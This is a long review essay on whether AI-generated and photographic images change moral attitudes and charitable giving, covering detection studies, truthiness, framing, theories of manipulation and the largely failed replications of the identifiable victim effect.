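# AI-generated images and moral persuasion: the evidence, the threat models and the safeguards

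## The question, the terms and what image generators change

Charities, political campaigns and governments use pictures to raise money, win support for policies and turn people against an enemy. For more than a century, they have relied largely on photographs. They can now also use image generators, programs that produce a picture from a written description or from other pictures. How much do pictures change people's moral and political views, how long do the changes last, and are generated pictures more or less effective than photographs?

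An appeal for famine relief could use either of two pictures. One is a photograph of a hungry child whom the photographer met in a clinic. The other shows an equally thin child in a similar clinic, but an image generator made it from a one-sentence description, and the child never existed. Either picture might sadden viewers, persuade them that rich countries owe more aid, or bring in donations. But the photograph is also evidence of a sort, because a photographer was there with the child, while the generated picture is evidence only of what its maker wanted to show. A viewer who takes it for a photograph will miss that difference, and one who finds out later may hold it against the charity or the cause.

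An *emotive image* here is a picture meant to arouse feeling, such as pity, guilt, fear or anger, about what it shows. A picture with that purpose counts even if it arouses no feeling. A *moral attitude* is a person's view of what is right, who deserves concern or what ought to be done. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale such as 1 to 7. An *AI-generated image* is a picture made wholly or largely by a generative model, whether or not it looks like a photograph.

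### Four outcomes

Much loose talk about the power of pictures comes from running together four things that a picture might change.

The most immediate effect is on feeling, as when a viewer of a famine appeal reports more sadness or guilt than before. Belief concerns facts, such as how many people are hungry, whether a particular event took place, and whether the picture is a photograph. Attitude is the viewer's judgement of what should be done, for instance that the government should spend more on aid. Behaviour is what the viewer then does, such as giving money, signing a petition or voting differently. A stated intention to give is a survey answer, so it counts as attitude until the viewer gives money.

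A picture can easily change how people feel or what they do without changing their moral views. A viewer can feel dreadful about a child in a picture and still think that aid does more harm than good. Another viewer, who has favoured aid for years, may give ten pounds on seeing the same picture, with no change in attitude, because it appeared when giving was easy. Neither viewers' distress nor a jump in donations is therefore enough to show that a picture changed anyone's moral views.

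### How a persuasion experiment works

To measure how a picture affects what people think, a researcher has to know what the same people would have thought without it. Nobody can observe that, so the researcher randomly assigns people to groups that either see the picture or don't. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in age, politics, generosity and everything else, so a later difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from what they saw.

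The choice of comparison group matters as much as random assignment. If one group reads an appeal with a photograph and the other reads nothing, any difference could come from the words. A text-only control, in which people read the same appeal without the picture, isolates what the picture adds. Comparing a photograph with a generated picture is harder, because the two will differ in more than their origin, including the child's expression and the light. Researchers can use many pictures of each kind, or show everyone the same picture and vary only what they say about its origin. The second design tests only the effect of *believing* that a picture is AI-generated, not the effect of the picture itself.

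In most experiments, researchers question participants within minutes, when the feeling is fresh and participants may have guessed what the researcher hopes to hear. A second survey days or weeks later shows which effects last, but some participants drop out before then. If those who drop out of one group differ from those who drop out of the other, the groups are no longer comparable.

Studies report results in several units, and one experiment can illustrate them all. In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, Farooq and de Vreese (2025) showed 292 adults in the UK a mix of AI-generated and other pictures, of a kind that had circulated online as disinformation. They randomly assigned participants to pictures that looked more or less realistic, and more or less emotional. Participants saw each picture for ten seconds, then judged whether it was AI-generated and rated their confidence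 from 1 to 7.

When the AI-generated pictures looked unrealistic, participants correctly called them AI-generated 67 percent of the time, and when they looked realistic, 54 percent. That is a fall of 13 *percentage points* (though it is a fall of about 19 percent, which is why the two expressions need keeping apart). Average confidence fell from 5.40 to 5.06, or 0.34 *scale points*. Whether 0.34 is a lot depends on how widely answers vary anyway, so researchers divide by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread, which here was about 1.54:

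(5.40 − 5.06) / 1.54 ≈ 0.22 *standard deviations*

By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The paper prints 1.54 as the effect size, but that looks like the standard deviation used in the division. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 means that a random judgement of an unrealistic picture would be more confident than a random judgement of a realistic one about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. With two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a *correlation* of about 0.11 between realism and confidence, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that realism accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variation in confidence.

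The difference was nonetheless highly statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Significance depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the effect, and Farooq and de Vreese analysed 1,460 judgements. These came from only 292 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the number of judgements suggests.

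The experiment measured people's beliefs about where pictures came from and their confidence in those beliefs, but not their moral attitudes. It found that emotional pictures were no more likely than the others to pass as authentic. That null result is weak because the researchers chose the pictures by asking a test panel how negative or positive each one was, which captures the direction of a feeling better than its strength.

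### What generators change

Deceptive and manipulative pictures long predate image generators. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of what generators could do by October 2026, points out that staging, darkroom work and misleading captions had long complicated the idea of a photograph as a record. Painters and actors have depicted invented victims for much longer. Generators mainly change how much it costs to make such images and who can make them.

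Generating an image now costs a few cents. Google's product announcement *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* lists the company's cheapest current model at 3.4 cents and four seconds per picture, at a resolution of roughly a thousand pixels a side. Google's best model costs about four times as much, 13.4 cents, according to a price table from the technology news site The Decoder. A thousand versions of the famine child would therefore cost between $34 and $134. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion pictures a week with that company's products alone. Most of these presumably have nothing to do with persuasion, so the number shows little beyond how ordinary the tool has become.

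The low cost of generated images matters most because it allows many variants of the same picture. A charity with a photographer in the field can choose only among the pictures taken, while one with a generator can vary the child's age, sex and surroundings at will and keep whichever version raises the most money. Experiments are needed to measure how much this selection gains, which depends on how much pictures differ in their effect.

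Generators can also show the same character in several pictures. Wu and colleagues note that one Google model accepts up to fourteen reference pictures and keeps five characters consistent, so an invented child can appear at home, in the clinic and, months later, recovered. They also observe that agreement between pictures is weak corroboration when the pictures share a common reference. Viewers, however, are used to treating such agreement as a sign of truth.

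A charity that uses a generated image of a child needs no child's consent and sends no photographer to intrude on a family in crisis. These are real advantages, but the image shows no real person whom a journalist could find or who could object that the caption is wrong. The same software works equally well on real people who never agreed to its use. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that X Corp. and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for the use of personal information in sexualized deepfakes.

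Finally, a generator, unlike a camera, can show events that have not happened. In May 2023 a fabricated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon drew official denials and coincided with a brief dip in share prices. Newer models can search the web while generating an image, and Wu and colleagues warn that a real street sign may now appear in a picture of an invented incident. Campaigners can also use generators, without deceiving anyone, to show a city under water in 2080 or a village after a war that diplomacy might still prevent.

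### Can people tell?

In the usual test, people see photographs mixed with AI-generated pictures and say which is which. If the mix is even, people who guess will average 50 percent. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report average accuracy from just above 50 percent to 85 percent, and much of the difference seems to come from the choice of pictures.

A comparison across generators gives the clearest sign that AI-generated images are becoming harder to spot. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that AI-generated content became harder to tell from real content after January 2025.

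People scored higher in larger studies that used older images. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements from an online Microsoft quiz that people took in August 2024, and found that 62 percent were correct. Landscapes were the hardest to judge and portraits the easiest. Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, described a test in which more than 50,000 participants correctly identified 76 percent of AI-generated pictures and 74 percent of photographs.

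Two studies found very different rates of accuracy in identifying AI-generated pictures of people. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54 percent accuracy among 165 users, recruited largely through personal and professional networks. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found 85 percent among 1,664 people tested between August 2025 and January 2026. The studies used different generators and selected their images differently. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most convincing result, reasonably, because people who post such pictures do the same. Kim and Kim used portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, both of which have since had successors. Their more accurate participants tended to mention skin texture or a painted look, which suggests that they had learned to recognize the style of those models. Pavão's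 figure is probably the better guide to how well people identify a picture chosen to deceive them, despite the small sample.

Accuracy in Kim and Kim's study also varied widely around the average. Among people using phones, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or about 24 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

People's accuracy on AI-generated pictures means little without their accuracy on real photographs. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised about 80 percent of real photographs but only 58 percent of AI-generated pictures of everyday life, and 40 percent in a harder set, so they tended to assume a picture was real. People also mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones. The picture that fooled the most players in the Microsoft quiz was a genuine photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, with odd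 light and a helicopter's rotor blades frozen in mid-turn. Only 12.6 percent of players accepted it as real. Photographs of war and disaster often look strange, so people may be especially likely to make this mistake with emotive images.

People also tend to overestimate their ability to spot AI-generated faces, according to *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), an ANU news release on a test of 125 participants. Training can help somewhat. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), half an hour with an expert improved the judgement of US government analysts. But they took part in 2024, and the patterns they learned to spot may not appear in images from newer models. Everyone in these studies knew that some of the pictures were fake and looked for them. People scrolling through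 a feed usually do neither, so it seems safest to assume that most viewers will not recognise a well-chosen AI-generated picture without information from outside the picture.

### Deceiving and pressing

All of this concerns pictures that pass for photographs. A picture can also mislead without passing for a photograph, and it can affect people's feelings without misleading anyone. Where a picture comes from is a separate question from whether its message is true. Wu and colleagues describe an AI-generated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that never happened. The Chinese authorities detained its publisher even though the post correctly labelled the video as made by AI.

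The famine appeal shows how the two combine. If the charity prints the generated child above the words "Amina, six, photographed on Tuesday", it is lying about a person, even if every figure in the text is correct. If it runs an old photograph from another country's famine as if it were new, it also deceives, with no AI involved. But if the generated child appears with the word "illustration" beside it and accurate figures below, there is no false claim for a fact-checker to correct. The face may still make the viewer sad and draw a larger gift than the figures alone would have, as research on the identifiable victim effect (the tendency to help one specific person more readily than anonymous or statistical victims) suggests.

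People disagree about whether anything is wrong with the illustrated appeal. A defender can say that the need is real and that novels and films have always moved people with invented suffering. A critic can answer that the charity picked the face for its effect on donors, and that the need would be just as great if the face were less appealing. The critic can also say that even an image openly presented as an illustration suggests that hungry children look like this and live in places like this, and that a viewer can come to believe this without mistaking the picture for a photograph.

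## Theories of how a picture changes a moral judgement

Psychologists have proposed several ways the picture in a famine appeal might change what a viewer thinks or does. It can make the victim easier to imagine, make the words beside it feel true, or determine which part of the situation the viewer judges. It can also make the viewer wary, which usually weakens the other effects.

### Imagining the victim

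A face and a name give the viewer something definite to imagine. The theory is that a clearer mental image makes the viewer feel more sympathy and therefore give more. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* with two experiments, each with 168 people.

In the first study, in Bonn, participants read about one or five starving African children and said how much they would hypothetically give. Half saw the children's pictures and names, and half were told only the number of children. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how coherent their mental image of the children was and how much sympathy they felt. Those who saw pictures reported a more coherent image (3.71 versus 2.99). People with a more coherent image tended to report more sympathy, and people with more sympathy tended to say they would give more.

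The strength of such a chain is the product of its links. Each link is the number of standard deviations by which one measure rises when the one before it rises by one standard deviation:

0.20 × 0.17 × 0.29 ≈ 0.01

Two groups of equal size, one with pictures and one without, are two standard deviations apart on the first measure, so the chain accounts for a gap of about 0.02 standard deviations in gifts. The total gap was about 0.3 on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used to keep a few large gifts from dominating. The chain was statistically significant, but it accounted for only about a fifteenth of the difference it was meant to explain.

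In the second experiment, in Oregon, participants received $14 in real money and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some were asked to give for Rokia, a seven-year-old whose picture they saw, and others for an unnamed child. The picture again produced a more coherent mental image, which went with more sympathy, but sympathy hardly predicted giving. People who saw Rokia gave about $2.74 on average and the others gave about $2.94, a difference well within chance. How much good people thought their money would do and how much they would regret keeping it were better predictors of giving than sympathy.

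Neither experiment manipulated sympathy directly, so generous people may just report more of it. Dickert and colleagues accept that the causal order could be different. Still, the theory can be tested with AI-generated images. An invented face is as easy to imagine as a real one, so it should raise as much money, unless viewers withhold sympathy from a child they know does not exist. The theory does not predict whether viewers will change their minds about what rich countries owe.

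### Making a claim feel true

A picture can also make a claim more believable without providing evidence for it. People are more likely to accept the statement "Turtles are deaf" when a photograph of a turtle appears beside it, although the photograph doesn't show whether turtles can hear. Psychologists call this effect *truthiness*, a term borrowed from the comedian Stephen Colbert.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2012, Eryn Newman and colleagues showed people the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the person at work. *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) recounts that the photographs made people more likely to agree that a celebrity was alive. The photographs also made other participants more likely to agree that the same celebrities were dead.

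One of the two main explanations is that people treat any relevant photograph as weak evidence. The other is that a photograph makes a claim easier to think about, and people mistake this ease, which psychologists call *fluency*, for a sign of truth. *When photos backfire* (Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, 2021) separates these explanations using claims such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses." People who read this sentence think about shrimp first, so a photograph of shrimp should make the claim easier to think about, and a photograph of roses should make it harder. If fluency explains the effect, only the shrimp photograph should raise belief in the claim. If people treat photographs as evidence, either photograph should raise it.

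In the first of two experiments, 603 people accepted 53 percent of the claims without a photograph and 58 percent with a photograph of the first item. Photographs of the second item lowered belief when the first was already easy to picture. These results support the fluency theory, as does another of the 2012 experiments, in which a written description of the celebrity had about the same effect as a photograph. If ease of thinking explains the effect, an AI-generated image should make a caption feel truer even to viewers who know the image is AI-generated.

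Photographs have a small effect on belief. King-Nyberg puts it at about 0.2 standard deviations in earlier studies and found 0.24 when pooling three new experiments. In a fourth experiment, people judged 66 percent of claims true with a photograph and 63 percent without. For some claims, the photograph lowered belief. The effect is also weaker for subjects that people know well. It did not appear when each participant saw only claims with photographs or only claims without them, which matters for charity appeals because a donor who sees a single illustrated appeal has no unillustrated one to compare it with.

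The evidence on duration is mixed. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that the effect lasted at least 48 hours. *A picture corrects a thousand words*, a later study of 98 people, found no effect immediately or after 48 hours. However, a study of that size would miss an effect of 0.2 about half the time.

All these experiments used trivia or price forecasts, not moral judgements, but moral judgements often rest on facts. Someone who already believes that rich countries should feed the starving needs only to accept that people are starving before supporting a particular aid programme. A picture that makes "the blockade has emptied the clinics" feel true could change that person's view of the blockade without changing their principles.

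### Choosing what the viewer judges

A picture can change a moral judgement by changing how the viewer understands the situation, even if the viewer's values stay the same. Researchers call this *framing*. For example, a photographer at a clinic could photograph a thin child or a warehouse across the road where a militia is holding back grain. Both pictures would be true. The picture of the child suggests that the problem is a lack of food, so the obvious response is to send some. The picture of the warehouse suggests that somebody is to blame, and a viewer may conclude that sending more grain would only feed the militia.

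Framing does not depend on strong feeling. It predicts that two equally upsetting pictures of the same event can push opinion in different directions, and that the effect should shrink when viewers see both. *Mindfulness and media-driven prosociality* summarises research on war coverage in which photographs of casualties tend to provoke more opposition to a war than written reports do. Framing could help to explain this pattern, because a photograph of the dead leaves out what the war is supposed to achieve, which a written report usually mentions. But the photograph is also more upsetting, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of framing from the effect of emotion.

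Captions also frame pictures. *Beyond (Mis)Representation*, a study of false and misleading content about COVID-19, found that 35 percent of the items used a genuine, unedited picture or video with a false description. Only about 10 percent contained manipulated material.

Photographers choose the perspective, the frame and the moment, but *Hunters and Gatherers of Pictures* points out that they cannot control everything in a complex scene. If a photograph of a child in a clinic has a caption about shortages, a well-stocked shelf in the background might give a sceptical viewer reason to doubt it. The person prompting an image generator does not choose every detail either, but an unplanned shelf in a generated image is not evidence about any real clinic. A generated picture can therefore frame an issue as a photograph does, but without the accidental evidence that sometimes leads viewers to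 question the framing.

### Noticing the attempt

People learn from experience how advertisers and campaigners work. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright called this knowledge *persuasion knowledge* in 1994. A viewer who recognises a tactic starts to think about the sender. For example, a viewer who had been thinking about the sad child in a charity's close-up starts to ask why the charity chose that picture. The answer may be reassuring, since most people expect charities to ask for money and many don't mind.

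Viewers who feel pushed, however, may get angry and argue back, a response called *reactance*. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who sense a threat to their freedom to choose try to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what someone wants. On this theory, resistance should grow as the attempt to persuade becomes more obvious and insistent. An AI-origin label, a visible notice that a picture was made or altered with AI, could provoke reactance by reminding viewers that somebody made the picture for a purpose. Researchers have measured reactance to AI-generated pictures of disasters.

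Viewers may also turn away because a picture is too distressing. *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes* notes that fear appeals can overwhelm people, who then deny the problem, and that apocalyptic messages can make them distrust the messenger. The usual advice is to show people something they can do. The review found only one conservation experiment on a fear appeal, in which American students watched a video about whaling. They were more willing to help when the video contained more gore, and also when it showed a Greenpeace crew saving whales.

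### How stronger feeling can leave attitudes unchanged

These processes can run at the same time in one viewer. Suppose that a more harrowing picture of the child raises sympathy by half a standard deviation, and that each standard deviation of sympathy moves support for aid up by 0.2. Suppose it also raises the sense of being manipulated by half a standard deviation, and that each standard deviation of that moves support down by 0.2. The numbers are invented, but the sum is simple:

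(0.5 × 0.2) − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0

A picture may greatly increase sympathy without changing average support for aid, so a study that measures only one of these can misjudge its effect. The average could stay the same because suspicion offsets sympathy in each viewer, or because some viewers become more supportive and others less. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to measure feeling, suspicion and attitude in the same people.

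A picture may also lead viewers to a conclusion the sender did not want, because the strength of their feeling does not determine which conclusion they reach. Two people may grieve equally over a child killed in an air strike, while one decides that their country must join the war and the other that it must stay out.

### When an emotional appeal is manipulation

A picture can persuade unfairly by any of these routes. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and the main accounts lead to different conclusions about whether pictures are.

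On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. By that standard, truthiness seems manipulative, since viewers do not know why the claim feels true. But this account is a poor guide to emotion in general. Fear is a reasonable response to a burning building, and sadness may be just as reasonable a response to a famine. In *Seeing Gaza*, an essay on the daily flow of images from that war, Lloyd (2024) re-examines the familiar contrast between objective ethical thought and intense sympathy, and observes that people regard a total absence of empathy as a deficiency or a character flaw.

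Another account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that people manipulate others by trying to give them beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the standards the manipulators themselves think these should meet. A charity manipulates donors if it tries to make them sadder than it thinks a famine warrants, but an honest emotional appeal is not manipulation. By the same reasoning, a sincere fanatic who thinks no amount of hatred for the enemy is too much does not manipulate people by stirring up that hatred, which many people will find hard to accept.

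Moti Gorin, another philosopher, thinks the fault in manipulation is the manipulator's indifference to reasons. A manipulator may say only true things and arouse only fitting emotions, but does so because it works, whether or not it gives anyone a good reason to act. On another account, the fault is pressure, as when readers of an appeal are told that turning the page means letting the child die.

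Noggle's account seems the best place to start for pictures, because its test is whether a feeling fits the facts. Gorin's account is a useful addition now that a campaigner can generate a thousand faces and keep the one that raises the most money.

### Is empathy a good guide?

A picture that deceives nobody may still lead viewers to a bad decision. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that this is likely whenever empathy, by which he means feeling what you think other people feel, guides moral choices. In *Is empathy overrated?*, Bloom (2017) compares empathy to a spotlight because it is narrow and prejudice affects where it points. People cannot empathise with more than one or two others at a time, and they favour those who are attractive, familiar or similar to them. Empathy is also insensitive to the number of people affected.

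After the murder of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, the fairly affluent town of Newtown received so many gifts that volunteers had to fill a warehouse with toys nobody needed. More schoolchildren were murdered in Chicago that year, but their deaths received far less attention. Bloom also imagines a vaccine that makes one eight-year-old girl very ill, in a case where stopping the programme would kill a dozen other children. People can see the girl suffer, but nobody can identify or photograph the children the vaccine is saving, so pictures will tend to increase sympathy for her regardless of how many others would die.

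In *Empathy and Its Discontents* (2017), Bloom adds that empathy can motivate cruelty and aggression, which is the obvious worry about atrocity pictures in wartime. He recommends compassion, meaning caring about others without sharing their pain, and cost-benefit reasoning. He does not deny that empathy sometimes does good.

Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017), including the psychologist Paul Slovic, answered Bloom in a commentary with the same title. They agree that empathy is a poor guide to right and wrong, but think compassion is no better. They say that much of the research Bloom cites against empathy measured something closer to what he calls compassion. They also argue that emotion does not cause every bias. People may prefer saving 20 lives out of 25 to saving 22 out of 300, for example, because they misjudge costs and benefits. Most importantly, they argue that deciding what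 is right is not enough to make people do it, and that some form of emotion "may be a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for action". A shocking picture can prompt someone to set up a monthly donation, which continues after the feeling has gone.

Others defend empathy. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, argue that people can choose to imagine what someone else feels, so reason can direct empathy towards those it would otherwise miss. Someone can imagine the suffering of one person in a large group, then remind themselves that everyone else's suffering is just as real. Zaki, in *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, likewise attributes many of empathy's limits to people's motives, which can change, rather than their capacities.

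The reply from Västfjäll and colleagues is convincing about motivation, but "necessary" is probably too strong. In the Oregon experiment, people gave at least as much without a picture, and their gifts were only weakly related to the sympathy they reported. Regret did predict giving, so some emotion may still have been involved, but not the pity that a child's face is meant to arouse. Both sides agree that a feeling about one victim is a bad measure of how many others there are or who needs help most. An emotional picture can therefore be a fair way to get people's attention, but a bad basis for choosing between famine relief and a malaria programme.

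### Three pictures of the same famine

Suppose the famine is real and the charity's figures are correct. The charity could use a true photograph, a staged one or an AI-generated image with a clear label.

A true photograph of a starving child can still be manipulative, even though the child was there and was that thin. If the photographer passed over a hundred hungry children to find the one closest to death, and the charity expects donors to take that child as typical, then the charity wants donors to feel something it knows the facts do not support. A caption saying how common such cases are would largely remove the objection.

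In the staged picture, a photographer gives a healthy child an empty bowl and asks for a sad face. The charity uses the picture to give donors a false belief about this child in order to get their money. That is trickery even if the sadness donors feel is in proportion to a real famine and the total they give is exactly right. *Hunters and Gatherers of Pictures* notes that people tend to believe that what they see in a photograph really happened, even if someone posed it. If the caption said "posed by a model", the picture would be an illustration, and the charge of deception would mostly no longer apply.

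Labelling the AI-generated image keeps viewers from believing the child is real, provided that they notice the label and understand it. The label doesn't show whether the child looks like the children in the clinic, or why the charity chose this face. If the charity tested many versions and kept the one that raised the most money, without asking whether it was representative, the appeal would be manipulative on Gorin's account despite the label.

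Viewers cannot reliably tell these cases apart by instinct. They can see from the label that the third picture was made for a purpose, so they may resist it even if the charity took care to make it representative. The photograph of the most desperate child in the clinic carries no similar warning.

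## Experiments with pictures in charity appeals

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling, discussing how much it is worth paying to prevent deaths, wrote that a particular person's death arouses anxiety, guilt and awe, but that "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". Psychologists later called this difference the identifiable victim effect and tested it mostly with appeals for money. Many participants had real money to give or keep, which makes these experiments unusually good evidence about behaviour, but few of the experiments varied only the picture.

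### The original experiments

Schelling's idea is hard to test because anything that identifies a victim also describes the victim. A donor who gives to a seven-year-old girl may care more about young girls. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) avoided this problem by using no pictures or names. In a laboratory game, students started with $10 each, and half lost it in a draw. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, known only by a number. They gave an average of $3.42 if they had already drawn that person's number and $2.12 if they were about to draw it.

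The researchers then asked 234 people around Pittsburgh to give some of the $5 they had just earned for a survey to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. People gave $2.93 when the letter said the charity had chosen a family for the house, and $2.33 when it said the charity would choose one. Nobody learned which family it was, so seeing a face cannot have caused the difference.

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked 247 students in Jerusalem how much they would give towards a drug that could save a sick child's life. Students who were given no details about the child offered 47 shekels on average. Those who knew the child's age offered 26, those who knew the age and name offered 73, and those who also saw a picture offered 84. Only the version with the picture drew reliably larger offers than the version with no details. The dip to 26 shekels is probably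 noise, since each version had only about thirty students and their answers varied enormously.

In a second experiment, the age, name and picture together raised distress from 3.96 to 5.3 on a 7-point scale, but ratings of sympathy and compassion did not change reliably. A third experiment used real money and raised twice as much for one child as for a group of eight, but everyone in it saw pictures, so it cannot show what a picture adds.

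In the best-known experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006, *Sympathy and callousness*) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each for a survey, then handed them a letter about Save the Children. Some letters had a few lines about the life of Rokia, the seven-year-old from Mali whom Dickert and colleagues later used in Oregon, along with her picture. Others had figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People gave an average of $2.83 after the letter about Rokia and $1.17 after the letter with figures. In a later experiment with 159 people, the averages were $2.38 and $1.14, and people whose letter had both Rokia and the figures gave only $1.43.

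Half of the participants in the first experiment read a short explanation of the identifiable victim effect before the appeal. The explanation reduced the average gift to Rokia to $1.36 but did not increase giving in response to the figures.

Rokia's picture may not explain the extra $1.66, because the two letters differed in several other ways, any of which could have raised the gifts. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that Rokia's letter told a story and explained how a gift would help her, while the other letter listed facts about whole populations, including adults, and did not explain what a donation would do.

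### How small the average effect is

A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined the results of 41 comparisons from 13 articles on the identifiable victim effect. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was .05, with a 95 percent interval from .003 to .10.

A correlation of .05 means that identifying the victim accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. This is equivalent to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. Gifts in the Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of about $2, so an effect of average size would have raised the average gift by about 20 cents, rather than the observed $1.66. If gifts followed a bell curve, someone who saw an identified victim would give more than someone who did not in about 53 of 100 random pairings.

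A charity would still benefit from an extra 20 cents on top of $1.17, but a researcher would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. Kogut and Ritov's first two experiments and the first Rokia experiment had about thirty per group. With groups that small, a difference must reach about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a study that detects a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations will exaggerate it at least fivefold.

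Lee and Feeley concluded that the effect was most reliable for a photographed child in poverty. The average correlation was .07 in studies that used a picture and .01 in studies that did not. But the difference was well within what chance could produce, so it is weak evidence that pictures matter. Of the fifteen study features Lee and Feeley examined, only the number of identified victims made a statistically significant difference.

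Other fundraising techniques have small effects too. *What works to increase charitable donations?*, a review of 21 earlier reviews, found an average correlation of .08 across all kinds of intervention. It listed emphasising individual beneficiaries among the techniques with the most robust support, though any bias in the original studies would also affect its findings.

### The failed replications

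Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect than experiments that don't, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Lee and Feeley looked for this bias by plotting the results of small and large studies, and saw no serious cause for concern. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the same studies with statistical models that estimate and correct for the bias. They found moderate evidence of publication bias and strong evidence that there was no effect. Their corrected correlation was .002, which would be a difference of less than one cent in the Rokia experiment. In a peer review of another paper, Feldman adds that the three studies with the most statistical power had found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

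Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the Rokia experiment with hypothetical donations. In the original, the type of victim explained .06 of the variation in gifts. In the replication it explained .000, with a 95 percent interval from .000 to .003, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The interval rules out anything like the original result, but it only just includes Lee and Feeley's average, because .003 corresponds to a correlation of about .055.

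*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans and analysed data from 1,835 of them. Participants imagined they had earned $5 and chose how much to give to a sick child or a group of sick children. Including a name, age and picture made no reliable difference to how much participants chose to give or how much distress or sympathy they felt.

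Defenders of the effect can object, with some justification, that people offer plenty of hypothetical money whatever the appeal looks like, because it costs them nothing. Majumder and colleagues' participants offered about $3 on average, more than Rokia had raised in real money, and many chose the full $5, so a picture could not raise their gift. However, offers on the same $5 scale still differed by about 0.2 standard deviations when the child was Russian. Kogut and Ritov had also used hypothetical money in the experiment that failed to replicate, so hypothetical money alone cannot explain that failure. The objection is stronger for Rokia, since the original participants had five real dollars to give.

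Another possibility is that audiences have changed. The early participants were mostly students, and online survey-takers in 2019 may have seen many more appeals built around one child. Majumder and colleagues doubt that time explains their result, because other psychological findings from the 1980s and 1990s have replicated well. But those findings concerned how people rate themselves and think about money, and had not been used in the meantime to ask for donations. In the original Rokia experiment, people who had just read about the effect gave her less, which suggests how an audience might change. If enough people now recognise the tactic, the effect could have been real in 2005 but gone by 2019, and so of little use to fundraisers today.

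Feldman co-wrote both replications, so it helps that other researchers have reported similar results. Moche and Västfjäll (2021), whom Feldman cites, found no overall effect in three studies with 1,508 participants. Västfjäll had earlier worked with Slovic on research supporting the effect.

### What the picture itself adds

Hart and colleagues varied the text and the picture separately in an experiment with 1,085 Americans. Participants read about either one girl, Rokia, or girls across Kenya, in otherwise identical text accompanied by a photograph of a child, a map or no image. The researchers used photographs of three children so that one unusually appealing face could not decide the result. Participants said how much of a possible $50 prize they would give.

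The photograph did not reliably change what participants felt or how much they would give, with either text. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that even this sample may have been too small to detect a correlation of .05. Participants also promised money they might never win. The money was real in Dickert and colleagues' Oregon experiment, where people who saw Rokia also gave no more than people asked to help an unnamed child. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that adding a child's photograph to an appeal has a large effect on the average person.

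Some photographs might still work better than others. The usual advice to show a sad face rests largely on *The Face of Need*, by Deborah Small and Nicole Verrochi (2009). They found that people who saw a sad face in an appeal felt sadder and gave more than people who saw a happy or neutral one. They think viewers catch the emotion from the face.

A picture of a happy face can show donors what their money achieves. Save the Children decided to use more positive pictures after its own two-year research project, according to *Charitable crowdfunding donation-intention estimation depending on emotional project images* (Bak, Yeu and colleagues, 2024). Bak and colleagues showed 64 people positive, negative and neutral pictures from a Korean donation website while recording activity at the front of the brain. Participants were about equally willing to donate after positive and negative pictures,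 and less willing after neutral ones.

With 64 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the effects of happy and sad pictures. The pictures also came from real campaigns, so they differed in much more than expression. An image generator would allow a better-controlled test, because it can change a face's expression while changing little else. The researchers' interviews with fifteen donors are more informative. The donors also felt sorry for the people in the cheerful pictures, because of the conditions they lived in. A picture of a smiling child in a poor home may therefore be an emotive image, just like one of a crying child.

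A face also shows, or seems to show, which group a person belongs to, and this can reduce giving. In India, Deshpande and Spears (2016) found that identifying beneficiaries lowered donations to people from lower castes. An average effect near zero could therefore include some appeals in which a picture raises donations and others in which it lowers them.

### Trials in real fundraising

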